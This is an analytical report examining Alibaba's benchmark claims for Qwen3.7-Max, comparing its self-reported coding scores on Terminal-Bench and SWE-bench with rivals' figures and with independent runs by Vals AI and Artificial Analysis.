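Alibaba appears to have copied its rivals' self-reported scores. Its table matches both the 65.4% that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4.6 in its own report and the 67.9 for V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting in DeepSeek's model card, which NVIDIA reproduces. A new run with a different time limit would be unlikely to match either figure exactly, let alone both. TechInformed reported that a third-party run of Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2 for the public leaderboard scored 62.9, give or take 2.7. Reruns can differ by far more than that. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scores 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 according to NVIDIA's copy of the developer's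 figures, but 54.7 according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* by Vals AI, a company that tests models.

The SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude and DeepSeek in Alibaba's table also match the developers' own, so the near-tie on that test probably compares runs in different harnesses too.

If Alibaba did copy the Claude score, the two models took the test under quite different conditions:

| | Alibaba's run of Qwen3.7-Max | Anthropic's run of Claude Opus 4.6 |
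|---|---|---|
| Harness | Terminus-2 | Terminus-2 |
| Time limit | Five hours | The benchmark's limit for each task |
| Hardware | 12 cores and 24 GB | The recommended amount for each task, with a ceiling at three times that |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 15 |
| Score | 69.7 | 65.4 |

The longer time limit is very unlikely to have hurt Qwen3.7-Max, because a model that finishes early can stop, and it could easily account for the model's whole lead. Claude failed 34.6% of its attempts. If half of those failures came from running out of time, and Claude would have completed a quarter of the timed-out attempts with five hours, it would gain 4.3 points, equal to Qwen's lead. The first assumption is in line with the study by Buchanan and colleagues, and the second is a reasonable guess.

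It is harder to tell whom the comparison with DeepSeek or Kimi favours, since that depends on the limits their developers chose. Buchanan and colleagues found, though, that Kimi K2.6 in Terminus-2 was among the combinations whose attempts timed out most often under normal limits.

If Alibaba reran every model with five hours, the comparison is fair on time, and the only remaining objections are chance and the choice of harness. But the table would then imply that Claude scored no higher with the extra time than in Anthropic's own result, which would be surprising.

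Copying rivals' published scores is common, and there is a reasonable argument for it. A developer usually knows how to get the best out of its own model, so using its published score protects it from a careless rerun. Poolside also copied scores, explaining that its own set-up might put other companies' models at a disadvantage. But the comparison is fair only if the newcomer tests its own model under similar limits, or publishes a second score obtained under them. Alibaba could have run Qwen3.7-Max again with the benchmark's limits, at little cost for a company of its size.

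### What 89 tasks can show

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so its scores are imprecise even under equal conditions. By the formula used for SWE-Bench Pro, a single run that solves 69.7% of the tasks has a standard error of about 4.9 points, compared with 1.8 points for SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks.

Alibaba averaged five runs, which makes 445 attempts. Using 445 in the formula would be correct only if Qwen3.7-Max had the same 69.7% chance of solving every task, so that all the uncertainty came from luck in the individual attempts. The standard error would then be 2.2 points. If the model instead always solved the same 62 tasks and always failed the other 27, all five runs would produce the same score, but the standard error would still be 4.9 points, because another set of 89 tasks could easily have contained a few more that it can solve, or a few fewer.

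*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting.

This kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified corresponds to about 3.6 points on 89 tasks, if results vary as much between attempts. Averaging five runs reduces that to 1.6. The rest of the original 4.9 points comes from the choice of tasks, which contributes about 3.3 points however often Alibaba repeats the test. (The two parts combine as squares, so 3.6² + 3.3² is roughly 4.9².) Qwen's five-run average therefore has a standard error of about 3.7 points, only about a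 quarter less than the original 4.9.

As with SWE-Bench Pro, using the same tasks for every model cancels some of this uncertainty in a comparison. The most favourable assumption for Alibaba is that exactly the same tasks are hard for every model, which leaves only the noise between runs. Qwen's lead over Claude would then be about 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly convincing, although the difference in time limits could still explain it. Its lead over DeepSeek would be only 0.8 standard errors, assuming DeepSeek's score is also an average of five runs, and its lead over Kimi about 1.3, so the order of the top three in Alibaba's table could easily be luck. If the models' strengths are unrelated, even the lead over Claude falls to 0.9 standard errors.

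Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points on tests like this unless the testers have published and matched their settings. Qwen3.7-Max's lead over DeepSeek doesn't meet that standard, and its lead over Kimi only just does.

In June, WinBuzzer's *Alibaba Pitches Qwen3.7-Plus as Computer-Use AI Agent* (2026) reported that Alibaba's cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus scored 70.3 on Terminal-Bench, 0.6 points more than Qwen3.7-Max. That gap is about half a task, too small to show that Plus is the better model. But the benchmark gives a buyer whose work resembles these tasks no reason to pay for Max, which cost $2.50 per million input tokens when Plus cost $0.40.

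### Version 2.1

Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) came out two weeks before Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Alibaba's headline score still came from version 2.0. This is understandable, since a company can't rerun everything in the two weeks before a launch and Alibaba's rivals had published scores on the old version.

Buchanan and colleagues led the repairs. They used AI agents to review each task's files, earlier attempts and users' complaints, and propose repairs that the maintainers accepted or rejected. In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the task's release. Eight had an unsuitable environment, often with too little memory or time for even the known correct solution to run reliably. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

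Several tasks changed from nearly impossible to fairly easy. The pass rate on "polyglot-c-py" across the agents in the study rose from 5% to 80% after the team repaired its tests, which had been rejecting valid solutions. Pass rates fell on a few others. In "overfull-hbox", a broken container had led the grader to accept wrong answers, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the team fixed the container.

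Most scores rose. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, while the two weakest agents scored lower. The ranking stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.958, but some agents moved by up to three places. Those changes are small for a leaderboard of 19 agents but large compared with the gaps in Alibaba's table, where four models are within 4.3 points of one another.

A straight line fitted to the 19 results converts a version 2.0 score of s to a version 2.1 score of about 2.1 + 1.04s. Qwen3.7-Max's 69.7 would become 74.6. The line predicts 72.7 for the original DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek later reported 72.1. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line, so the prediction for any single model is unreliable.

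Alibaba's settings make the conversion even less reliable. Part of the gain in version 2.1 comes from raising time and memory limits that had been too tight for some tasks. Qwen3.7-Max already had five hours and 24 GB of memory in May, so its score of 69.7 may include some of that gain, and adding 5 points would then count it twice.

Scores from later versions of Terminal-Bench are even less comparable with Qwen3.7-Max's 2.0 score. The Terminal-Bench team built version 3.0 as a harder test, and GPT-5.6 Sol led it with 34.4%. A newer model can therefore score half as much on 3.0 as Qwen3.7-Max did on 2.0 and still be much better at terminal tasks.

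## Comparisons with Claude, GPT and Grok models

Alibaba's launch chart compares Qwen3.7-Max with five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's own Qwen3.6-Plus. Claude is the only American model on the chart, which doesn't include OpenAI's GPT or xAI's Grok models. At least one website claims that Qwen3.7-Max beat GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20.

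Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a newer model in the five weeks before Qwen3.7-Max launched. Compared with Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.7-Max falls behind on SWE-Bench Pro, and its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 shrinks to the equivalent of about a quarter of a task.

### Alibaba's own comparisons

The Decoder reproduces twelve bar charts of Alibaba's test results, in which Qwen3.7-Max leads or ties on most tests and Claude Opus 4.6 wins three. Claude did better on NL2Repo, which tests building whole repositories, and on CoWorkBench, a test of office and professional work that Alibaba designed. It also won on ClawEval, where it scored 70.4 to Qwen's 65.2.

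Qwen3.7-Max beats Claude only narrowly on several benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud lists scores of 76.4 for Qwen and 75.8 for Claude on MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, and 41.4 and 40 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. In a separate chart of average rank across eight benchmarks, Qwen3.7-Max is just below Claude Opus 4.6.

Kimi K2.6 came closest to Qwen3.7-Max on SWE-Bench Pro, scoring 59.5 according to Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.7 Max* (2026). It was 1.1 points behind, or about eight of the 731 tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

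Alibaba reported no Claude result for its demonstration of Qwen3.7-Max, a 35-hour job of speeding up code for a new chip. In Alibaba's tests, Qwen3.7-Max made the code 10 times as fast, compared with 7.3 times for GLM-5.1, 5 times for Kimi K2.6 and 3.3 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On KernelBench L3, a standard test of similar work, Claude Opus 4.6 produced faster code in 98% of cases and Qwen3.7-Max in 96%, both well ahead of the other three models. Claude was therefore the rival most likely to match the tenfold speedup.

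### Where the GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20 claim comes from

Alibaba does not appear to have compared Qwen3.7-Max with either model, and the text of its launch post mentions neither. In its press release for the Hangzhou summit, Alibaba called Qwen3.7-Max "competitive with leading frontier models" without naming any. Six days later, in Singapore, it said Qwen3.7-Max had beaten Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, but it mentioned GPT, Claude and Gemini only as peers, without version numbers (Zawya, *Alibaba Cloud unveils advanced agentic AI ecosystem for global customers*).

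*Alibaba Qwen3.7 multimodal flagship* (2026), an unsigned entry on a website that tracks model releases, claims that the Max and Plus versions outperform GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20 on Arena's leaderboards. Those rankings are based on users' votes, not on SWE-Bench Pro or Terminal-Bench results. The entry is also unreliable on basic facts, since it wrongly describes Qwen3.7-Max as open-weight.

The claim about Arena may still be true. The Qwen3.7-Max preview ranked thirteenth for text in May, and SuanNi's *Qwen 3.7 Debuts* lists the models ahead of it as versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4. If that list is complete, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20 both ranked lower. But it may be incomplete, because it doesn't include GPT-5.5, which Build Fast with AI's *Qwen3.7 Max Preview* (2026) puts in the top five.

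Claude ranks above Qwen on the same leaderboard, the reverse of Alibaba's result. In the weekly ranking for early August, published in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 points and the Qwen preview had 1,475. On Arena's scale, a 30-point gap means voters would prefer Claude's answer about 54 times in 100. The ranking reflects which answers people prefer in open-ended conversation, so neither this result nor a win over GPT-5.2 on the same board is evidence about programming.

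GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20 both had newer successors by May. OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April, and the research group Epoch AI dates the beta version of Grok 4.3 to 17 April. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Qwen3.7-Max has 153.2 points and Grok 4.3 Beta has 148.9. Their uncertainty ranges overlap (150.8 to 160.4 for Qwen, 146.2 to 155.3 for Grok), so Qwen3.7-Max was only probably ahead.

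### The rivals' self-reported scores

Anthropic published a table of coding scores when it launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Kaviani's *Opus 4.7 is now available in Kiro* reproduces what appears to be that table, which also covers Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.2 figure below comes from Anthropic's February launch of Opus 4.6, as reported in Briefly's *Anthropic improves AI coding with Claude Opus 4.6*. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from the blog of CodingFleet, a software vendor.

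| Model | Released | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Set-up on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | | 64.7 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 53.4 | 65.4 | Terminus-2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 57.7 | 75.1 | Harness of OpenAI's choosing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 64.3 | 69.4 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 58.6 | | |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20 May 2026 | 60.6 | 69.7 | Terminus-2, five hours per task, model decides how long to reason |

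An empty cell means the score or setting is missing from these tables and articles, though the developer may have published it elsewhere. Grok has no row because neither Alibaba's chart nor Anthropic's April table includes a Grok model.

"GPT-5.2-Codex" could mean either the version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI tuned for programming or GPT-5.2 running in the Codex harness. Either way, Qwen3.7-Max scores 5 points higher on Terminal-Bench, though with a time limit that the benchmark's rules don't allow. On SWE-Bench Pro, Qwen3.7-Max scores 2.9 points above GPT-5.4, and the older GPT-5.2 presumably did no better than GPT-5.4. So the website's claim would probably hold for GPT-5.2 on both coding tests as well, if the published numbers are taken at face value.

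GPT-5.4 scores 75.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is 5.4 points, or almost five tasks, above Qwen3.7-Max. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* warns that the GPT-5.4 score isn't directly comparable with the others because of the harness. That warning is fair for Claude's scores but may matter less for Qwen's. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's disadvantage in Terminus-2 disappeared when the model had far more time, and Qwen3.7-Max had five hours. GPT-5.4 might therefore have scored close to 75.1 under Alibaba's conditions.

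Alibaba's table lists scores of 57.3 and 65.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but some aggregator sites list the same two scores for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Alibaba's April model. The Claude figures are reliable, since Anthropic announced the 65.4 in February, before the Qwen preview existed, and Digital Applied also attributes the 57.3 to Claude. The Qwen3.6 figures are harder to trace. Build Fast with AI wrote on 19 May that Alibaba had published no official SWE-Bench Pro score for that preview. Someone may have copied the wrong column of a table, or the two models may have scored the same.

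### Against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.9 points higher than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* also reports this increase. Opus 4.7 leads Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 60.6, by 3.7 points, slightly more than the lead Alibaba reported for Qwen3.7-Max over Opus 4.6.

The true gap between Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max is probably wider, because their scores come from different versions of the test. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4 in Anthropic's run and 57.3 in Alibaba's, which used a refined task set. If Opus 4.7 also gained 3.9 points in Alibaba's run, it would score 68.2 and lead Qwen3.7-Max by 7.6 points, or about 56 tasks. That is about three standard errors, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. The adjustment is rough, since it depends on a single model and Opus 4.6's score varies a good deal between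 testers. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 both scored higher on Alibaba's tasks than on the originals, so there is little reason to expect Opus 4.7 to score lower.

GPT-5.5 is closer, scoring 58.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is 2 points (about 15 tasks) below Qwen3.7-Max. If Alibaba's refined version of the test raised every model's score by 3.9 points, GPT-5.5 would reach 62.5 and move ahead. Qwen's lead therefore holds only if GPT-5.5 would score less than 2 points higher on Alibaba's version than on OpenAI's.

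Qwen3.7-Max scored 69.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Opus 4.7 scored 69.4. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the 0.3-point difference is about a quarter of a task, and even a small benefit from the five-hour limit would reverse it. GPT-5.5 was clearly stronger on this benchmark, since CodingFleet's comparison with Qwen3.7-Max describes Terminal-Bench as GPT-5.5's best result and SWE-Bench Pro as one of Qwen's best.

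On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.7-Max tied with Opus 4.6 but scored 80.4% to Opus 4.7's 87.6%. That is a difference of 36 tasks out of 500, again about three standard errors. The result is consistent with SWE-Bench Pro, although contamination makes SWE-bench Verified a weak guide to ability and the companies ran it in different harnesses.

Anthropic had an even stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 77.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Leaving it out of the comparison was reasonable because Alibaba's customers could not have bought it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic was withholding it from the public over safety concerns.

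### Why compare with Opus 4.6?

Alibaba's choice of Opus 4.6 is fairly defensible. A launch table takes time to prepare because every rival has to go through dozens of tests, some with five runs or jobs lasting many hours. Opus 4.6 had been out for more than three months, long enough for others to measure it. TechInformed notes two entries for it on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard within days of its release. It also wasn't a weak opponent, since its reasoning version still stood slightly above that of Opus 4.7 in IT之家's August ranking, by 1,505 points to 1,502. Alibaba also named the version, so anyone who knew Anthropic's range could see that it was not the newest.

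Alibaba's table includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which seriously weakens the argument that the company lacked time to test newer models. Epoch AI dates DeepSeek V4 Pro to 24 April, eight days after Claude Opus 4.7 and one day after GPT-5.5. Alibaba says it ran all the rivals on its refined SWE-Bench Pro, so it tested DeepSeek's model within 26 days, whereas it had 34 days to test Opus 4.7.

Alibaba may not have needed to run Terminal-Bench on Claude models itself. It appears to have copied Anthropic's published score of 65.4 for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had also published a score of 69.4 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's table had been public since April, although Digital Applied suggested on 25 May that coding scores for Opus 4.7 weren't yet widely published. Build Fast with AI quoted Opus 4.7's SWE-Bench Pro score of 64.3 the day before Alibaba's launch.

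Alibaba used GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, to look for cheating in its KernelBench runs, so lack of access also doesn't explain the missing GPT models. If the chart had included GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7-Max would still have been ahead on SWE-Bench Pro but would have lost first place on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.4 outscored all five models in the chart.

Judging by the scores, Qwen3.7-Max seems to have been about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, or perhaps slightly ahead of it, and behind Opus 4.7, released in April, on repository work. Alibaba may have had an innocent reason for leaving Opus 4.7 out of the table, such as choosing Opus 4.6 for comparison early in training and keeping it for consistency, but that would only justify including Opus 4.6, not omitting Opus 4.7.

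When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on August 3, it claimed a narrow win on key benchmarks over Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). Kimi K3 had been released 18 days earlier.

### Later models' scores

Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, scored 69.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, according to CodingFleet. Qwen3.8-Max reportedly scored 67.7, which is 7.1 points above Qwen3.7-Max and higher than Opus 4.7's score from April. In the week Qwen3.8-Max launched, Claude Opus 5 led Arena's web-development ranking with 1,705 points. Kimi K3, which Alibaba said Qwen3.8-Max had narrowly beaten, was second with 1,676, and Qwen3.8-Max was fourth with 1,668.

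The gap on SWE-Bench Pro has since grown. *Qwen 3.7-Max*, a page by FlowHunt, which offers many models through its own software, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9, 22.2 points above Qwen3.8-Max and 29.3 above Qwen3.7-Max. This score should be treated with some caution because the benchmark notes in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* cover other tests but not SWE-Bench Pro.

Scores that high also reflect programming ability less than they seem to. If about 30% of the public tasks are broken, as OpenAI found, a model that scores 89.9 must have passed at least about two thirds of the broken ones. The newer models are better than Qwen3.7-Max, but the last 20 points on this benchmark are a poor measure of how much better.

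Terminal-Bench 4.0 separates the models more sharply. FlowHunt lists Qwen3.7-Max at 1.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 56.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6%. Qwen3.7-Max's 69.7 from May was on the old version, and version 4.0 has much harder tasks. A high score on the old version is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do the work that leading models can now do.

Anthropic also discloses more about its Terminal-Bench 4.0 result than Alibaba did about its scores in May. It gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5 and names the reasoning setting. It also checked its set-up by running Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, compared with 51.8% on the public leaderboard. However, Anthropic reports Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each at the reasoning setting that produced its highest score, and the best of several noisy results tends to be slightly too high.

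Alibaba made stronger claims for Qwen4-Max, released in November, than for Qwen3.7-Max. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reports the company's claim that the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks and outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba also said that Qwen4-Max beats Qwen3.8-Max while using fewer tokens. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, so if Alibaba is right, it has closed most of a very large gap in about three months. The Business Times gives no scores and doesn't name the benchmarks, so the size of any lead is unknown.

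## Tests by outside evaluators

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two companies that test models, produced most of the outside coding scores for Qwen3.7-Max. Neither confirmed Alibaba's headline figures. Vals AI measured 59.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 10.5 points below Alibaba's 69.7%. Nobody outside Alibaba appears to have published a SWE-Bench Pro result for the model.

Qwen3.7-Max scored 68.8% on SWE-bench Verified when Vals AI tested it, 11.6 points below the 80.4% Alibaba reported. Other developers' models scored much closer to their reported results in Vals AI's tests.

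### Artificial Analysis

Qwen3.7-Max scored 50.8% on Terminal-Bench Hard in tests by Artificial Analysis. Alibaba's 69.7 is from a different test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the lower score does not contradict it.

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark* describes tasks in software engineering, system administration and data processing. The company lists this test separately from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses the 89 tasks of version 2.0 in repaired form. The scores show that Terminal-Bench Hard has fewer tasks. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) reproduces the company's ranking of 79 models on 7 June, and all the leading scores correspond to a whole number of passes out of 132, such as 67 for Qwen3.7-Max's 50.8%. That fits 44 tasks with three attempts at each. Artificial Analysis also makes three attempts per task on its newer terminal tests. Three attempts at 89 tasks would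 make 267, and no whole number of passes out of 267 rounds to 50.8%.

Qwen3.7-Max came eighth. GPT-5.5 led with 60.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 58.3% and GPT-5.4 with 57.6%. The scores closest to Qwen's were those of Claude Opus 4.7, which had 51.5% and one more successful attempt, and KAT-Coder-Pro V2, which had 49.2% and two fewer. With only 44 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is between 4.4 and 7.5 points, depending on how much the three attempts at each task agree, so the order of the models from third place to twelfth could largely be luck.

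Scores on Terminal-Bench Hard and Terminal-Bench 2.0 can't be converted into each other. GPT-5.4 Mini outscored Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench Hard, 52.3% to 51.5%, but trailed it by more than 23 points when Vals AI ran Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of that difference may come from the two evaluators' settings.

Artificial Analysis's other coding score is for SciCode, a set of 288 small programming problems taken from 80 laboratory problems in 16 scientific fields. LLMBase, a website that republishes Artificial Analysis's results, lists Qwen3.7-Max at 48.8%. Alibaba reports 53.5%, a difference of 4.7 points, or 13 to 14 problems. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts and runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another. A different prompt or a lucky run could easily explain the difference, so it is only weak evidence that Alibaba's figure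 is too high.

Qwen3.7-Max came third on *ITBench-AA*, which tests a related skill, finding the cause of failures in computer systems. Artificial Analysis built the test with IBM. Each model receives a saved record of an incident, including alerts and event logs, and must identify the components responsible. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42%, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 47% and GPT-5.5 at 46%.

FlowHunt lists a score of 1.5% for Qwen3.7-Max on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If that figure comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark's 66 tasks three times each, it would be three passes in 198 attempts. The model's overall rating from Artificial Analysis fell from 56.6 in May to 29 on the current index because the company replaced easier tests with harder ones such as Terminal-Bench 4.0.

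### Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.0 run

Vals AI came closest to repeating one of Alibaba's headline tests. It ran all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Terminus-2, the harness Alibaba used, and says it followed the benchmark's standard configuration with a time limit. Qwen3.7-Max scored 59.18%, ranking ninth of 67 models. That score equals 158 passes in 267 attempts, which would be consistent with three runs of the 89 tasks.

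The table compares scores from the models' own developers with those from Vals AI on two tests.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, developer | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Vals AI | SWE-bench Verified, developer | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 69.7 | 59.2 | 80.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.9 | 56.2 | 80.6 | 77.4 |

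Chance is unlikely to explain Qwen's 10.5-point drop on Terminal-Bench. If single runs on 89 tasks vary by about 3.6 points, as estimated earlier from the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the difference between a five-run average and a three-run average has a standard error of about 2.6 points, a quarter of the drop.

The time limit is a much better explanation. Alibaba allowed five hours per task, and Vals AI's attempts with Qwen3.7-Max lasted 11 minutes on average. Hardware and sampling settings could also have contributed. Vals AI sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and Alibaba used 1.0.

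Vals AI's set-up seems sound, since its scores are close to those on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. The leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 in Terminus-2 at 80.4%, and Vals AI measured 80.5%. For GPT-5.5, the leaderboard lists 78.2% and Vals AI measured 76.4%, a difference within the leaderboard's margin of error.

Qwen3.7-Max still scored higher than every rival in Alibaba's table, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 4.3 points to three quarters of a point, equivalent to two thirds of a task. Kimi K2.6 scored 57.3%, and the three closest rivals ranked in the reverse of Alibaba's order. These results support the suspicion that the five-hour limit accounted for most of Qwen's lead over Claude.

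Qwen3.7-Max and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by 0.3 points in their developers' own scores, but Opus 4.7 led by 9.4 points, or about eight tasks, when Vals AI tested both under the same settings. GPT-5.5 scored higher still, at 73.2%.

Qwen3.7-Max beat GPT-5.2 (51.7%) and Grok 4.20 (40.5%) on this test, as claimed. But it scored lower than both on Vals AI's run of SWE-bench Verified, with 68.8% compared to 75.8% for GPT-5.2 and 72.2% for Grok 4.20.

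Vals AI measured 61.05% for Qwen3.7-Max and 52.8% for the cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus on the repaired version 2.1, a gap of about seven tasks. Artificial Analysis also found Max ahead on Terminal-Bench Hard, by 50.8% to 47.0%. These outside results give buyers a reason to prefer Max, whereas Alibaba's own figures had Plus slightly ahead.

### The SWE-bench Verified gap

FlowHunt lists two SWE-bench Verified scores for Qwen3.7-Max, 68.8% from an independent evaluator and 80.4% from Alibaba. The independent score comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which ranks the model 69th of 88 entries. It equals 344 of 500 tasks, compared with 402 for Alibaba's score. The margin of 2.07 points that Vals AI published is the standard error for a single run.

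The models closest to Qwen3.7-Max in that ranking were GPT-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, both at 69.0%, and DeepSeek V3.2 at 67.6%. Several of Alibaba's earlier and smaller models scored higher, including Qwen3.6-Plus at 73.4% and the small open model Qwen3.6-27B at 70.0%.

Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness that gives the model only a command line, so the model has to search, read and edit files with ordinary commands. Alibaba's internal harness also had a tool for editing files. Without one, changing three lines in the middle of a long file requires a command that finds and replaces exactly those lines, and a misplaced quotation mark can ruin the edit.

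Other models also scored lower with Vals AI than in their developers' tests, but by much less. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists self-reported scores of 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 78.8% with Vals AI, and 80.2% for MiniMax M2.5, which scored 74.2%. Across these two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the three rivals in the table above, the drops ranged from 1.8 to 6.0 points and averaged about 4. Qwen3.7-Max dropped 11.6 points, so roughly 7 or 8 points of its drop, close to 40 tasks, need an explanation specific to Qwen.

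A difference in model version is unlikely to explain the difference in scores. Vals AI used Alibaba's API and dated its notes on the model 22 May, so it probably tested the 20 May snapshot. Alibaba may have tested a slightly earlier snapshot for its launch post, but a few days of final training would rarely change a coding score by this much.

Vals AI tested Qwen3.7-Max with the option that keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which Alibaba recommends for agentic work, and allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output, as in Alibaba's sample configuration. Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max did worse than the ordinary version on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and attributes this to the reasoning mode. Reasoning could also have hurt Qwen3.7-Max's results, but the model used reasoning on Terminal-Bench too and ranked ninth.

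Vals AI mentions no step limit for this test. A limit should have lowered scores most on long tasks, but Qwen3.7-Max matched Qwen3.6-Plus on the 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours, with both solving 38%. It did worse than Qwen3.6-Plus on easier tasks, solving 82% against 86% of those under 15 minutes and 64% against 71% of those between 15 minutes and an hour. Qwen3.7-Max also used about as many tokens per task as Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't seem to have stopped early.

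The harness is the most likely cause, because it is the main thing that changed between Vals AI's two tests. Vals AI used the same provider for both and lists a single set of settings for the model, yet Qwen3.7-Max ranked near the top in one and near the bottom in the other. The losses on easy tasks also look more like the result of clumsy edits or badly formed commands than a lack of programming ability. The harness isn't a complete explanation, since Terminus-2 also makes the model work through a terminal. But many Terminal-Bench tasks involve writing new files or running programs, whereas every SWE-bench task requires changing existing code.

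A command-line harness does not hurt every model. Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex harness. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-Max does not have the problem either, and scored 85.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

Such choices can affect scores considerably. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, test environments and token limits for its *SWE-bench Verified* together, and scores rose significantly. The harness now provides two editing tools besides the command line, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Running Qwen3.7-Max with this harness would be a good test of the harness explanation. If the score rose to nearly 80%, the missing editing tool would probably explain the lower score.

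A run by Epoch AI would also test whether Alibaba's 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified is too high. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes later repository history so that models can't copy answers from them. Alibaba doesn't describe taking these precautions in its own run, but there is no direct evidence that Qwen3.7-Max copied answers in this test.

### The scores in the Motif 3 report

*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report by Motif Technologies on its own model, lists Qwen3.7-Max at 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 75.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 53.5% on SciCode. These scores appear to offer independent support for Alibaba. The report attributes its comparison scores to the benchmarks' leaderboards.

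At least two of those three scores are Alibaba's own, since the 80.4 and the 53.5 match its figures exactly. Outside evaluators measured 68.8 and 48.8. The other four models' SWE-bench Verified scores match Vals AI's exactly, so that row compares Alibaba's result for Qwen with an outside evaluator's results for its rivals. It shows Qwen3.7-Max 3 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Vals AI's ranking shows it 8.6 points behind.

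The source of Qwen3.7-Max's 75.0% score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is harder to identify. It isn't Vals AI, which measured 61.05%. The four rivals' scores, from 61.8% to 65.9%, each correspond to a whole number of passes out of 267, so they probably come from an evaluator that ran the 89 tasks three times. Artificial Analysis is the obvious candidate, since *Motif 3* cites several of its other leaderboards. No number of passes out of 267 gives exactly 75.0%, but someone may have rounded the score, since seven of the report's sixteen scores for Qwen3.7-Max are whole numbers.

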